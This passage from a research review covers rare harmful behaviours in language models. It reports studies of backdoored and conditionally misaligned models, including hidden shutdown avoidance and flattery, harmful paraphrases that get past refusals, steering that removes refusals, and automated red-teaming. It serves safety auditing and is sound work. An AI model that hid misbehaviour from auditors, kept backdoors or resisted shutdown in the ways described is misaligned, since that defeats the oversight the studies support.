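The researchers used a sampling method designed for rare events to estimate how likely each paraphrase was to produce a harmful answer. Then, for each of 100 requests, they drew 100 new answers to the original wording and 100 to the paraphrase with the highest estimate. The table gives the percentage of requests with at least one harmful answer.

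| Model | Original wording | Worst of 25 paraphrases |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 11 | 61 |
| Phi-4 | 5 | 31 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 17 | 64 |

Some of the changes were very large. For one request about spreading prejudice, the estimated chance that Phi-4 would give a harmful answer rose from about one in a million to 19 per cent.

These results are for the worst paraphrase, so a typical one would have a smaller effect. Drawing new answers reduced the risk that the chosen paraphrase had a high estimate only by luck. Angell and colleagues judged the paraphrases generally equivalent to the originals, but some were milder. In their published examples, one paraphrase dropped the user's admission of trickery and another dropped a mention of violence. Some of the extra compliance may therefore have occurred because the requests were less obviously harmful.

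Sampling 100 answers to each of the 25 paraphrases would take 2,500 answers per request. For Phi-4 and Qwen, that would have exposed failures on at least as large a share of requests as 10,000 answers to the original wording did, although the two tests used different numbers of requests. So repeating one prompt thousands of times can be a slow way to check whether a behaviour remains.

### Misbehaviour that depends on context

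Some models misbehave only when a prompt resembles part of their training data. Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Conditional misalignment*, starting from a known problem called emergent misalignment. When developers fine-tune a model on a narrow set of bad examples, such as code with security flaws, the model can start giving malicious answers to unrelated questions.

The researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 on mixtures of insecure code and ordinary helpful conversations. They then asked the models eight general questions, such as how to make money quickly, both with and without an instruction to format the answer as Python code. The table gives the percentage of malicious or otherwise misaligned answers.

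| Model and share of insecure code | Plain questions | Code-style format |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, 20% | under 0.4 | 22.3 |
| GPT-4o, 90% | under 0.4 | 25.0 |
| GPT-4.1, 20% | under 2.1 | 31.2 |
| GPT-4.1, 90% | under 2.1 | 43.3 |

An auditor who used only the plain questions would have concluded that mixing in helpful conversations had nearly solved the problem.

The evidence is weaker when the helpful training comes afterwards. Dubiński and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o first on insecure code alone and then on 10,000 helpful conversations. Misaligned answers to plain questions fell almost to zero. With the code-style format they fell to 0.41 per cent, which is ten times the rate on plain questions but only about ten answers out of 2,400. The original GPT-4o gave none. The later training therefore suppressed most of the behaviour, even in the format that best revealed it.

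A third experiment shows that context can hide a behaviour. The researchers trained ten versions of GPT-4.1 on data that included 90 answers consistent with Hitler's biography, and added an instruction during training to adopt an unexpected character when roleplaying. This technique, called inoculation prompting, is meant to stop the model from learning the behaviour as its default. The researchers later asked each version its name 1,000 times without the instruction, and four never answered "Hitler". When the researchers restored the instruction, the models gave that name almost every time. They left out one version in which the technique had failed. An auditor would have had little chance of discovering this by asking the plain question more times.

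In all these experiments, the researchers deliberately trained the bad behaviour into the models. The results show that a model can pass a test and still have the behaviour, but they don't show how often ordinary post-training makes bad behaviour depend on hidden conditions.

### Evidence from inside models

Before the current debate about diversity, Jain, Kirk and Lubana (2023) concluded in *Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks* that fine-tuning rarely changes a model's underlying capabilities and usually adds a thin "wrapper" that changes how the model uses them. A few steps of further training could restore an ability that had seemed to disappear, even when the developer didn't intend to restore it.

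Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues later found a similar pattern in a commercial model, GPT-4o (*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, 2025). They used a sparse autoencoder, which breaks a model's internal activity into simpler components called features. One feature was associated with toxic characters. Amplifying it made the original GPT-4o, which had received no harmful fine-tuning, give malicious answers. Weakening it reduced misalignment in versions that had received harmful fine-tuning.

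The original model therefore already contained the mechanisms for this kind of answer. But amplifying a feature changes the network directly, so the result does not show that a prompt could have the same effect. Wang and colleagues also found that training on 200 benign examples fully suppressed misalignment on their tests. Dubiński and colleagues' results are a reason to repeat such tests with prompts that resemble the original bad data before concluding that the behaviour is gone.

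Fine-tuning can also hide safe behaviour. *Trained on Harm, Still Refusing* (2026) describes three models that overwhelmingly complied with harmful requests after fine-tuning on 300 harmful examples. A simple classifier applied to their internal activity could still separate harmful from harmless requests, scoring above 0.97 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. According to *Finding and Reactivating Post-Trained LLMs' Hidden Safety Mechanisms* (2026), training for reasoning and other special skills can mask a model's refusals, and adjusting a few layers can restore them.

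These results support the wrapper account in both directions, but the classifier result is the weaker evidence because a model may represent the difference between two kinds of request without using it to decide what to write. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) urge researchers to consider carefully what the mere presence of information in a network can prove.

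### Further training as a test

If training only suppresses a behaviour, more training may bring it back. The forum post *sleeper agent backdoor results are messy* describes attempts to remove a backdoor, a behaviour that appears only when the prompt contains a trigger. The researchers trained Llama models to repeat a hostile phrase in response to the trigger, then fine-tuned them on harmless answers.

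Training on ordinary helpful answers mostly removed the backdoor from one version of the 70-billion-parameter model but failed on two others. Training all three to talk like pirates made the backdoor disappear, but it returned when the researchers trained them to talk normally again, so the pirate training had only suppressed it. In some other runs, the backdoor faded early in the removal training and came back as the same training continued. No method the researchers tried removed the backdoor from one 8-billion-parameter model without badly damaging its other abilities.

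Other implanted behaviours are less durable. The same post reports that ordinary training removed the backdoor from three models built by other people. *Towards Robust Model Organisms for Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) cites work from the same year in which fine-tuning on unrelated, harmless data erased most implanted behaviours. But the pirate result shows that a behaviour may be suppressed rather than erased even if its rate is zero immediately after training.

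*Suppressing Misaligned Behaviors in Language Models, Durably* (2026) proposes a more complete test. Researchers measure the behaviour right after suppressing it, then train the model further in two ways, once on the data that originally produced the behaviour and once on unrelated reasoning problems. They also check that the model has kept its general abilities. If the behaviour returned after the unrelated training, that would be stronger evidence that it was still there, because the unrelated data contains no examples of it, whereas a model trained on the original data might have relearned it.

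A comparison model can help to show whether finetuning recovers a hidden behaviour or teaches a new one. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) tested five pairs of models. One model in each pair had a hidden behaviour, such as flattering users or avoiding shutdown, that appeared only in narrow situations. The researchers trained both models on 450 blatant examples of the behaviour while changing only 5 per cent of their parameters. In every pair, the model with the hidden behaviour learned to show it across many situations faster than its control did. The researchers knew which behaviour to look for and had a matching control, which an auditor of a commercial model would usually lack.

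### Filtering pretraining data

Developers can keep a model from learning a subject by removing it from the pretraining data. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, did this with text related to biological threats. They trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, and their stricter filter removed about 8 per cent of the pretraining documents. The filtered models did no worse on unrelated tests and scored no better than chance on one version of a test of hazardous biology knowledge.

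The filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on 300 million tokens of the kind of text that had been filtered out. Earlier safeguards added after pretraining had failed within several hundred steps. In the clearest comparison, the researchers fine-tuned their models on ordinary Wikipedia text, which should teach little about biological threats, and the filtered models' scores did not improve. Models protected by circuit breaking, a post-training method that disrupts the internal processing of harmful text, quickly regained their hazardous knowledge. This would be expected if circuit breaking had hidden the knowledge and filtering had prevented the models from learning it.

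Filtering can also be more precise than removing whole documents. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, removed individual medical words and passages from training data, using medicine as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge. Their largest model, with 1.8 billion parameters, scored around chance on two medical exams. A model trained on unfiltered data would have needed only about one seven-thousandth of the computing power to predict medical text as well. The effect grew with model size. The filtered models also learned to refuse medical questions better than an unfiltered model did.

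Results from November 2026 make filtering look less durable. *DETER* (Glarou and Jaggi, 2026) also filtered out medical documents, then measured how much medical text a model needed to catch up with an unfiltered one. At about 1 billion parameters, it needed only 100,000 tokens, roughly the length of a novel. That is too little text to contain much of medicine, but Glarou and Jaggi tested how well the model predicted medical text, which can improve when it picks up the style and vocabulary. O'Brien and colleagues tested answers to specialist questions, and this difference in measures may explain much of the contrast between the two results.

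Glarou and Jaggi then added a step that repeatedly trained the model during pretraining to predict medical text badly. This raised the amount of text needed for relearning to about 2.1 million tokens, 20 times as much as with filtering alone. The result complicates using slow relearning as evidence that knowledge is absent, because it can also mean that earlier training made the subject harder to learn.

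A model without dangerous knowledge can still use such knowledge when the prompt supplies it. O'Brien and colleagues' filtered models answered questions about biological threats well when the prompt included a passage containing the answer, as could happen if the model could search the web. Circuit breaking helped prevent this, but no combination of defences withstood fine-tuning and a supplied passage together.

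Filtering has also worked less well against toxic language and compliance with harmful requests. O'Brien and colleagues suggest this is because specialist facts come from a small set of documents, while toxicity and compliance don't depend on precise knowledge. Many of the requests in Angell and colleagues' experiment, such as those for deceptive emails or threatening letters, required little specialist knowledge. A model that can write an ordinary letter has most of what it needs to write a threatening one, so filtering is unlikely to remove these answers from the tail.

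## How can auditors estimate the probability of outputs too rare to sample?

Auditors can estimate some very low probabilities by sampling from an altered model that fails more often and correcting the estimate for the alteration, or by extrapolating from the prompts that bring the model closest to failing. These methods need far fewer answers than direct sampling, but they can badly underestimate a risk if the model fails in ways that rarely appear in the auditor's samples. Most tests so far have used small models or simple stand-ins for harm.

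### The limit of direct sampling

If an output has a small probability p, the chance that n samples all miss it is about e^(−np), which falls to 5 per cent when np is about 3. An auditor who finds no failures in n samples can therefore be 95 per cent confident that the failure rate is below about 3/n. At that confidence level, bounding the rate at one in a million takes about three million samples with no failures.

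Bounding a failure rate with greater confidence takes more samples. In *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability*, Kim, Gu and colleagues (2026) found no failures in a million tests of some models on simple mathematics problems, but the 99 per cent confidence interval for the failure rate still extended to 5.3 in a million.

If the auditor sampled all n answers from one prompt, the bound applies only to that prompt. If each answer was to a different prompt drawn at random from real use, the bound applies to the average failure rate in real use, and the model could still fail much more often on a few prompts. In both cases, the bound holds only if the judge misses no failures.

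Measuring a rate takes many more samples than bounding it. To estimate a rate p with a standard error of a tenth of p, an auditor needs about 100/p samples, which is 10 million for a rate of 1 in 100,000. In the earlier example of reward training with β at 0.1, the probability of a harmful answer fell from 5 per cent to about 2 in a million. Measuring it to this precision would take about 1,900 samples before training and more than 40 million afterwards.

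### Importance sampling

Angell and colleagues, who found harmful answers in the tails of five post-trained models by drawing 10,000 samples per request, also tested a cheaper method. Importance sampling draws answers from a proposal model, a relative of the target model that gives harmful answers more often. It then weights each answer to correct for the difference. For k sampled answers to a prompt x, the estimate is

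(1/k) × Σ h(yᵢ) × p(yᵢ | x) / q(yᵢ | x)

Here p is an answer's probability under the target model, q is its probability under the proposal model, and h is 1 if the answer is harmful and 0 otherwise. The ratio p/q is the answer's weight. If the proposal model gives an answer a thousand times as often as the target model does, the answer's weight is 0.001.

The proposal produces a given harmful answer with probability q, and the correction weights that answer by p/q, so on average it contributes exactly p, its probability under the target. This works as long as the proposal can produce every harmful answer that the target can.

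Suppose an auditor draws 500 answers from the proposal, and 50 of them are harmful, with a mean weight of 0.001. The estimated probability of a harmful answer from the target is 50 × 0.001 / 500 = 0.0001, or 1 in 10,000. At that rate, 500 answers drawn from the target itself would have a 95 per cent chance of including no harmful ones.

Angell and colleagues built their proposals with activation steering, which changes a model's internal activity while it writes. They compared each target's average activity on harmful and harmless requests to find a "refusal direction", then partly removed that direction so the model refused less often. They tuned the strength of the removal on a tenth of the requests.

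The resulting estimates matched those from direct sampling but used 10 to 20 times fewer samples, and 500 samples were enough to estimate probabilities of around 1 in 10,000. The method also worked on harmless questions, where the misbehaviour was flattering the user or inventing facts.

The method was hard to check at the lowest probabilities. The direct estimates used 10,000 samples, so a harmful answer with a probability of 1 in 10,000 would appear once on average and would not appear at all 37 per cent of the time. The published comparison also leaves out requests for which direct sampling found no harmful answers. For one request, the method estimated Phi-4's chance of a harmful answer at 5 in a trillion. The experiment could not confirm a probability anywhere near that low, so it is safer to treat the harmful answer as too rare to verify than to rely on the exact figure.

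Importance sampling still requires an accurate judge. In the example above, the target refuses slightly more often than the proposal, so an ordinary refusal has a weight of about 1.1. If the judge wrongly flagged one ordinary refusal among the 500 answers, the estimate would rise by 1.1/500, or 0.0022, which is 22 times the true rate.

An auditor also needs the target's weights to steer the model and calculate the probability of each sampled answer, so most outside audits of commercial models can't use this method.

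### Why a sharply peaked model can make the weights unstable

The worked example gave only the mean weight, but the reliability of the estimate depends on how much the weights vary. If all 50 harmful answers had a weight of exactly 0.001, the standard error would be about 13 per cent of the rate, and direct sampling would need about 560,000 answers to be as precise.

Suppose the target nearly always uses one wording for harmful answers, and the proposal usually uses others.

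| Harmful answers | Probability under the target | Probability under the proposal | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Favoured wording | 0.00009 | 0.001 | 0.09 |
| All other wordings | 0.00001 | 0.099 | about 0.0001 |

The true rate is still 1 in 10,000, and the proposal still fails 10 per cent of the time. But 500 samples have a 61 per cent chance of missing the favoured wording. The auditor would then see about 50 failures with nearly equal weights and estimate the rate at about 1 in 100,000, a tenth of the true rate. Nothing in the sample would reveal the mistake. If the favoured wording appeared once, the estimate would be about twice the true rate.

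Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, separate these two sources of error. With N samples, the variance of the estimate, as a fraction of the squared true rate, is

(1/N) × [(1 − r)/r + D/r]

The proposal's failure rate is r, and D is a chi-squared divergence, which measures how differently the two models divide their probability among the harmful answers. D is zero if they divide it in the same proportions, as in the example with equal weights. With the favoured wording, D is about 80, and the standard error rises from 13 to 127 per cent of the true rate.

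An answer's weight is the product of the ratios for all its tokens, so small differences between the models can have large effects. If the target gives each of 100 tokens a probability 1.1 times the proposal's, the weight of the whole answer is nearly 14,000. Angell and colleagues limited this build-up by taking only an answer's first tokens from the steered model and letting the target write the rest, which makes every later ratio one.

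Diversity collapse could make the problem worse. If post-training concentrates a model's harmful answers on a few wordings, as it often does with acceptable answers, a proposal that prefers other wordings will produce very unequal weights. Collapse could also help, because the proposal would have fewer wordings to cover. Neither study compared estimates for the same model before and after post-training, so both effects are inferred.

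### Training the proposal model

Steering needs examples, and Angell and colleagues also needed some harmful answers to tune their proposals, which may be impossible to collect when the behaviour is extremely rare. Yang and colleagues instead train the proposal by changing the target's weights. Their method, Iterative Unalignment, rewards the model for moving towards the rare event and penalises it for drifting from the target. The penalty is a KL divergence, which serves a similar purpose in RLHF. When the penalty was too weak, the proposal collapsed onto a few easy ways of producing the event, and the estimates were far too low.

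The researchers tested the method mainly on whether a chosen token appears anywhere in a short text. This test has little to do with safety, but its results can be checked accurately. At every step the model computes a probability for each token in its vocabulary, so ordinary samples can be used to estimate how likely a token is even if it never appears. This let the researchers check the method's estimates for events as rare as one in a billion.

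In a test on 50-token texts from GPT-2 Small, an old model with about 120 million parameters, Iterative Unalignment needed about 1,100 samples for 95 per cent of its estimates to be within a factor of ten of the true probability. Direct sampling needed about 92 million. The events tested had probabilities between 1 in 100 million and 1 in 10 million. Training each proposal took another 38,400 samples, but with all computation included, Iterative Unalignment still used only about 1/950 as much as direct sampling.

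The method helped less with more complicated events. When three tokens all had to appear, in any order, it used more computation than direct sampling in four of five cases. In the fifth and rarest case, with a probability of about 4 in a million, it used one-eleventh as much.

The probability of harmful advice is probably even harder to estimate. The researchers could make a token more likely by rewarding its probability, but no such formula exists for dangerous advice. Yang and colleagues suggest rewarding a necessary step towards the event, such as issuing a delete command for an AI agent destroying data. The reward has to cover every important route to the event, because the KL penalty cannot restore a route that the reward neglects. They also warn that the weights in a sample can be stable even if the proposal has missed a route.

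### Searching for rare answers without the weights

Dorman, Gillman and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models*, borrowed a method from statistical physics that needs only the model's answers. The software takes an answer, cuts it at a random point and has the model write a new ending. It then accepts or rejects the new version by a rule that favours extreme values of a chosen score. After many repetitions, the accepted answers follow the distribution

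p_λ(y) ∝ p(y) × e^(−λφ(y))

where φ is the score and λ sets how strongly the search favours extreme values. This has the same form as the optimum of reward training with a KL penalty, but the model itself does not change. The researchers ran the search at several values of λ and combined the results to recover the original probabilities. They did not need to know the probability of each answer, because p cancels in the weights.

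The researchers tested the method on an 8-million-parameter model trained on children's stories, estimating how often it would write something very hard to read. The search generated about as many tokens as direct sampling but could estimate probabilities orders of magnitude lower. Estimates for the rarest outputs were less stable, and some changed by nearly 100% when the researchers doubled the search length.

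Many of the extreme answers were gibberish that the readability formula scored as very advanced, such as a name that ended in dozens of repetitions of "ru". An auditor who used a judge model's harm score could have the same problem, because the search would also find answers that the judge wrongly scores as harmful.

The search needs a score that changes gradually as answers get closer to the event, which a yes-or-no judgement of harm doesn't provide. When Yang and colleagues tried the method on their token events, with slightly more computation than their own method used, it found no examples of events rarer than about 1 in 100,000. They were testing a rival to their own method, which is a reason for caution, but a search that changes one answer at a time could plausibly miss isolated events. An outside auditor would also need an interface that lets the model continue a partly written answer.

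### Forecasting the worst prompt

The methods described so far estimate how often a model fails on one prompt. A developer may also want to know how badly it will fail on the worst of the many prompts users will send. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) extrapolates this from a much smaller set of test prompts.

The researchers first measure the elicitation probability p of each test prompt and convert it to a score, −log(−log p), which uses natural logarithms and rises with p. Extreme-value theory, the statistics of maximums, suggests that the highest scores should rise roughly linearly with the logarithm of the number of prompts. They fit a line to the ten highest scores and extend it to the number of prompts expected in use.

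Suppose the highest elicitation probability is 1 in 1,000,000 among 100 prompts and 1 in 10,000 among 1,000 prompts.

| Number of prompts | Worst elicitation probability | −log p | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in a million | 13.8 | −2.63 |
| 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 9.2 | −2.22 |
| 10,000 (forecast) | 0.2% | 6.1 | −1.81 |
| 100,000 (forecast) | 1.7% | 4.1 | −1.41 |

Each tenfold increase in prompts adds 0.41 to the score, which divides −log p by 1.5. The forecast for 100,000 prompts is therefore e^(−4.1), or about 1.7 per cent.

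The forecast is sensitive to small errors in the measurements. If the highest probability among 1,000 prompts were 1 in 30,000 instead of 1 in 10,000, the forecast for 100,000 prompts would fall by a factor of five, to about 0.3 per cent.

Jones and colleagues tested the method on two Claude models and the corresponding base models, using requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used samples of 100 to 1,000 prompts to forecast the worst result among 10,000 to 90,000 prompts. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72 per cent of the time and too low 34 per cent of the time. A simpler method, which fitted a bell curve to all the scores, gave forecasts that were too low 72 per cent of the time.

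The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, a factor of about 50. If that average covers the same forecasts as the 72 per cent, the other 28 per cent were off by at least 3.5 orders of magnitude on average, a factor of about 3,000.

The true values in this test were also proxies for harm. Measuring elicitation probabilities by repeated sampling takes a lot of compute, so the researchers mostly calculated the probability of one fixed sentence of instructions, which excludes every other way of giving the same help. In a smaller test on Claude 3.5 Haiku, they sampled at least 100 answers to each of 10,000 prompts and checked for a telltale keyword. The average error was only 0.17 orders of magnitude. In 75 per cent of cases, they correctly predicted whether the worst prompt's elicitation probability would exceed one half.

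Diversity collapse could make these measurements harder to collect. A prompt with no failures among 100 answers has an estimated probability of zero, so it has no usable score. In the Haiku test, when fewer than ten prompts for a substance had produced a failure, the researchers raised the number of answers per prompt to 500. If post-training made harmful answers rarer, even 500 answers per prompt might not produce enough failures.

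Jones and colleagues also forecast the chance that the model gives at least one harmful answer when it answers each prompt once. Their forecasts from 1,000 prompts were off by an average of 1.3 orders of magnitude.

All these forecasts assume that future prompts resemble the test prompts. Users who adapt their requests to get around a model's refusals would break that assumption. The tests also extrapolated by a factor of at most about 1,000, so a forecast for billions of prompts would go well beyond them.

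Angell and colleagues made a related forecast without fitting a line. They estimated the risk of 7,725 paraphrased requests, used a random 30 per cent to predict the worst risks among the rest, and reported accurate predictions. But the paraphrases came from only 309 original requests, so nearly every request in the remaining 70 per cent would have had close variants in the 30 per cent used for prediction. The test therefore does not show how well the method would work on new kinds of request.

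### Sampling the prompts most likely to fail

Auditors can also apply importance sampling to prompts. Kim and colleagues wrote templates for school mathematics problems and varied the names and numbers to produce about 100,000 versions of each. Their software tests some versions, records which details appear in the failures, and samples versions with those details more often in the next round. It then weights the results to estimate the failure rate over all versions. At least 10 per cent of the tested versions are drawn from the original distribution, so no weight exceeds 10.

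This method works because failures cluster. In one template, 82 per cent of the failures of gpt-oss-20b, an open OpenAI model, involved the fraction 2/7. In the best case, for Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, the method needed 156 times fewer tests than uniform sampling. In most cases it cut the number of tests by more than half, but it saved almost none where failures were common and scattered.

The savings usually grew when Kim and colleagues took a majority vote over more answers to each problem. For one template, increasing the vote from 4 answers to 16 raised the saving for a Qwen model from 3.7-fold to 16.4-fold. Voting removes occasional errors, so the failures that remain are on problems the model consistently gets wrong. Diversity collapse also makes a model's answers to one prompt more consistent, so it might make the search more efficient even without voting. Kim and colleagues did not test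 this, and they expect the method to work less well on single answers.

Applying the method to harmful requests would require a template that covers the relevant ways of asking. The search must also find some failures before it can identify where they cluster, and it found too few for several combinations of model and template.

### RARETRAP

RARETRAP, which Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) describe in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, searches for rare failures across prompts without access to the target model's weights or token probabilities. It maps 200 random numbers to 40 points in the embedding space of a second, surrogate model, replaces each point with the nearest token and sends the resulting text to the target. Similar numbers tend to give similar prompts, so RARETRAP can change a prompt slightly and check whether the target's behaviour gets worse.

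The search proceeds in levels. The software tests 1,000 random prompts and keeps the 100 that produce the most severe behaviour. It makes small changes to these to generate 900 more, accepting only prompts at least as severe as the cut-off, and then repeats the process with a stricter cut-off. Each completed level represents a tenth of the one before, so the final estimate is

0.1^(number of cut-offs passed) × the share of the last 1,000 prompts that reach the target behaviour

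In one test, the target behaviour was an answer of at least 20,000 tokens from Claude Sonnet 4.6. Three successive cut-offs, at 878, 1,719 and 8,118 tokens, each contributed a factor of 0.1 to the estimate. About a third of the last set reached 20,000 tokens, so the estimate was 0.1³ × 0.335, or about 1 in 3,000. This took 3,700 tests. Direct sampling with the same number would have found only about one such answer. For GPT-5.4, the estimate was 1.3 per cent. In nearly all its longest responses, the model used its entire token limit for hidden reasoning and returned no visible text.

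These probabilities apply only to prompts that RARETRAP generates, whose 40 tokens need not form a sentence, let alone one that a user would write. One model, Phi-4-reasoning, ran past 20,000 tokens on all 200 prompts in its first test, which would make it unusable if ordinary prompts had the same effect. The estimates also depend on the surrogate. Nvidia's Nemotron-Nano-9B-v2 produced overlong responses to 55 per cent of prompts when it served as its own surrogate, but 0.9 per cent when the surrogate was a small Qwen model.

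Eshra and colleagues therefore describe the results as controlled reference measures, "not as estimates of deployment prevalence". If the surrogate stays fixed, an auditor can use these measures to compare models or to check whether a repair has made a failure rarer on the same prompts. Real conversations, such as those in OpenAI's Deployment Simulation, are a better basis for predicting how often users will see a failure.

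The study measured only overlong and repetitive responses. In four settings, its average estimates agreed with direct sampling, but it did not verify its estimates of much lower probabilities. Harmful content would be harder to measure because the search needs a severity measure with many levels. The judge that Angell and colleagues used has only five possible scores, so most refusals would tie at zero and the search could not rank them. Eshra and colleagues note that ties can bias their estimates.

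The study also used greedy decoding for the open models, so its search would usually miss a harmful answer that appears once in a thousand samples, no matter how many prompts it tried.

### Comparing the methods

| Method | Access needed | Tail covered | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct sampling | Answers | Answers or prompts, depending on what the auditor samples | Failures much rarer than 3/n |
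| Steered proposal (Angell and colleagues) | Model weights | Answers to one prompt | Harmful answers that the steered model rarely gives |
| Trained proposal (Yang and colleagues) | Model weights | Answers to one prompt | Routes to failure that the training reward neglects |
| Rewriting search (Dorman and colleagues) | Ability to continue a partial answer | Answers to one prompt | Failures that no gradual score leads towards |
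| Forecasting (Jones and colleagues) | Token probabilities or many repeated answers | Prompts like the test prompts | New kinds of request |
| Failure-prone prompts (Kim and colleagues) | Answers | Prompts from a template | Scattered failures and requests outside the template |
| RARETRAP (Eshra and colleagues) | Answers | Prompts that its surrogate generates | Prompts that real users send, and rare answers under greedy decoding |

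All these methods require the auditor to specify the behaviour in advance, so none would reveal a kind of failure that nobody had thought to look for.

A developer with access to the weights could cover both tails by using importance sampling to estimate each test prompt's elicitation probability, then forecasting that probability for the worst prompt in use. Angell and colleagues suggest this combination. The forecast uses only the ten highest scores, so if the estimates are noisy, some of those ten will be high by chance and raise the forecast. Drawing new samples for the top prompts before fitting the line would reduce this error. It would not fix underestimates that occur when the proposal distribution misses a prompt's most likely harmful wording, because those prompts never reach the top ten.

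Parulekar and Liu (2026) point out in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* that underestimates can hide real failures, while overestimates can cause false alarms and waste auditing effort. Squared relative error, a common way to score estimates, can penalize overestimates much more than underestimates. An estimate ten times too high scores 81, while an estimate of zero scores only 1, so a method that always reported no risk could appear more accurate than one that sometimes overestimated it. Yang and colleagues instead count how many factors of ten separate each estimate from the true probability, and treat an estimate of zero as an infinite error.

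## Does lower diversity make red-teaming easier or harder?

When the model being tested has less diverse outputs, its common failures are easier to reproduce but its rare ones are harder to find. Lower diversity is more clearly a problem in the model that writes the tests, because that model can produce thousands of prompts that all probe the same few weaknesses. Several studies have measured this lack of variety in test prompts, but there is little direct evidence about the effects of lower diversity in the model being tested.

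In automated red-teaming, a generator writes test prompts, the target model answers them, and a judge decides whether each answer is a failure. The generator and judge are often language models too.

### Reproducing a failure and checking a repair

Developers who find a harmful answer must reproduce it before they can study it, and later check whether a repair has worked. Both are easier if the model nearly always answers the prompt the same way. If it fails 97 per cent of the time, two clean answers after a repair are strong evidence of a change, because the unrepaired model would give two clean answers in a row only about once in 1,100 tries. If the failure is rare, they need as many clean answers as the number of samples it would take to find the failure, which was about 3,000 for the petrol answer after post-training.

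Lower diversity therefore makes red-teaming easier when the failure is the target model's usual answer to some prompt, but a rare failure may appear only once.

*Bloom* (Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues, 2025) describes an Anthropic tool that generates scenarios to test for a chosen behaviour, such as resistance to shutdown. To measure how well results repeat, the researchers ran 50 scenarios five times each and scored how strongly the target model showed the behaviour. Scores varied little between runs when a scenario's average was very high or very low, and most when it was in between. Part of this pattern is arithmetic, since an average near the end of a ten-point scale leaves little room for variation. Some of the variation may also have come from Bloom's simulated user, which adapts its messages to the target's replies.

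A single pass can be as misleading as a single failure. In Yadav (2026), *Generated Evaluation Suites as Diversity-Driven Search for Real Agent Regressions*, a customer-service agent passed three of seven tasks that needed a cancellation tool. When Yadav ran each task three more times, the agent passed 3 of 21 attempts, all on the same task. Two of the three original passes had been luck, so a pass after a repair could be luck too.

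Neither study compared targets with different output diversity. That collapse makes common failures easier to reproduce is an inference from how sampling works.

### Searching among refusals

Many red-team searches refine prompts that already seem close to eliciting a failure. A single answer shows only whether the model failed, but Jones and colleagues point out that the elicitation probability is continuous, so it can show that one refused prompt is much closer to failure than another. Suppose one prompt elicits a failure once in 1,000 answers and another once in a million. Ten answers to each would almost certainly all be refusals, so the search would have no reason to prefer either prompt. Jones and colleagues also used their forecasts of rare failures to divide computing power more efficiently between several generators.

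Tava (2026), in *Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming*, measured how often a generator in training gets no useful feedback. The generator wrote a group of 16 tests for each harmful behaviour and earned 1 for each success and 0 for each failure. The training algorithm, GRPO, compares each reward with the group's average, so a group with 16 identical results provides no signal. Early in training, about 4 per cent of tests succeeded and 39 per cent of groups had mixed results. By the end, about 40 per cent of tests succeeded and about 89 per cent of groups had mixed results. If only one test in 1,000 succeeded, independently of the others, fewer than 2 per cent of groups would contain a success.

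This is evidence that rare failures slow a search, but not that uniform refusals do. Each group held 16 different tests, and the target gave one greedy answer to each. Its refusals would all have scored zero even if they had been more varied. Varied refusals would help only if the judge gave some of them partial credit, for instance for disclosing something useful.

### How a test generator narrows

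A red-teaming generator can lose diversity in its own post-training and again when developers train it to find failures. Researchers have long documented the second loss.

Perez, Huang and colleagues at DeepMind had a language model write questions that might draw offensive replies from a chatbot (*Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models*, 2022). With a simple prompt and no further training, the model wrote 500,000 different questions, and 3.7 per cent of them drew offensive replies. After reinforcement learning with a weak KL penalty, more than 40 per cent did, but 78 per cent of the questions contained the word "invisible". Most were versions of one question about what the chatbot would do if nobody could see it.

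Hong, Shenfeld and colleagues (2024), in *Curiosity-driven Red-teaming for Large Language Models*, trace the pattern to the reward, which reinforces tests that work but not the search for new ones. As in other reward training, a stronger KL penalty preserves variety but lowers performance. *Explore, Establish, Exploit* (2023) reports an extreme case in which, without a reward for variety, one generator's prompts collapsed into near-nonsense such as "would you" repeated over and over.

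In Tava's experiment, the problem persisted with newer models and a more carefully stabilised training method. A 14-billion-parameter Qwen generator was trained against a small Phi-4 target, which was also learning to refuse the tests that had succeeded. In three runs, the average embedding distance between tests for the same behaviour fell by 37 to 39 per cent, while the share of behaviours on which the first test succeeded rose from at most 4 per cent to between 58 and 85 per cent. One broad kind of framing grew from 14 to 63 per cent of all successful tests.

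The loss is somewhat smaller than it looks, because the tests also became longer and the embedding model gives longer texts higher similarity scores. Comparing tests of similar length reduced the loss to between 28 and 32 per cent. Tava also stopped training after checks showed low diversity in all three runs, which could exaggerate the result. The starting generator was already a post-trained assistant, so the figures leave out any variety it had lost before the experiment.

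The narrowing would not have been visible from success rates alone, because by the end of every run at least one of eight tests succeeded for each behaviour. In two runs, diversity first rose to 1.4 and 1.7 times its starting level, so an early diversity check could also have missed the narrowing.

### Rewarding variety

Hong and colleagues added a novelty bonus, which is larger when a test shares few n-grams with earlier tests and is far from them in embedding space. In trials on small models, this produced more varied tests that were at least as effective. Rewarding variety in the target's answers worked less well, since old tests can keep producing new answers. The researchers also distinguish diversity from coverage, since three tests on unrelated subjects are diverse but leave most subjects untested.

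In *Diverse and Effective Red Teaming with Auto-generated Rewards and Multi-step Reinforcement Learning*, Beutel, Xiao and colleagues at OpenAI (2024) first used a language model to turn a dataset of past red-team requests into specific goals, each with its own test of success. They then trained a generator to pursue those goals. In the multi-step version, the generator made several attempts at each goal and received a higher reward for attempts that differed from its earlier ones. Another version measured only differences in style by removing the part of each embedding that reflected the goal.

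The table gives their results against GPT-4 Turbo. Higher diversity scores mean more varied tests.

| Method | Diversity | Style diversity | Success rate (%) |
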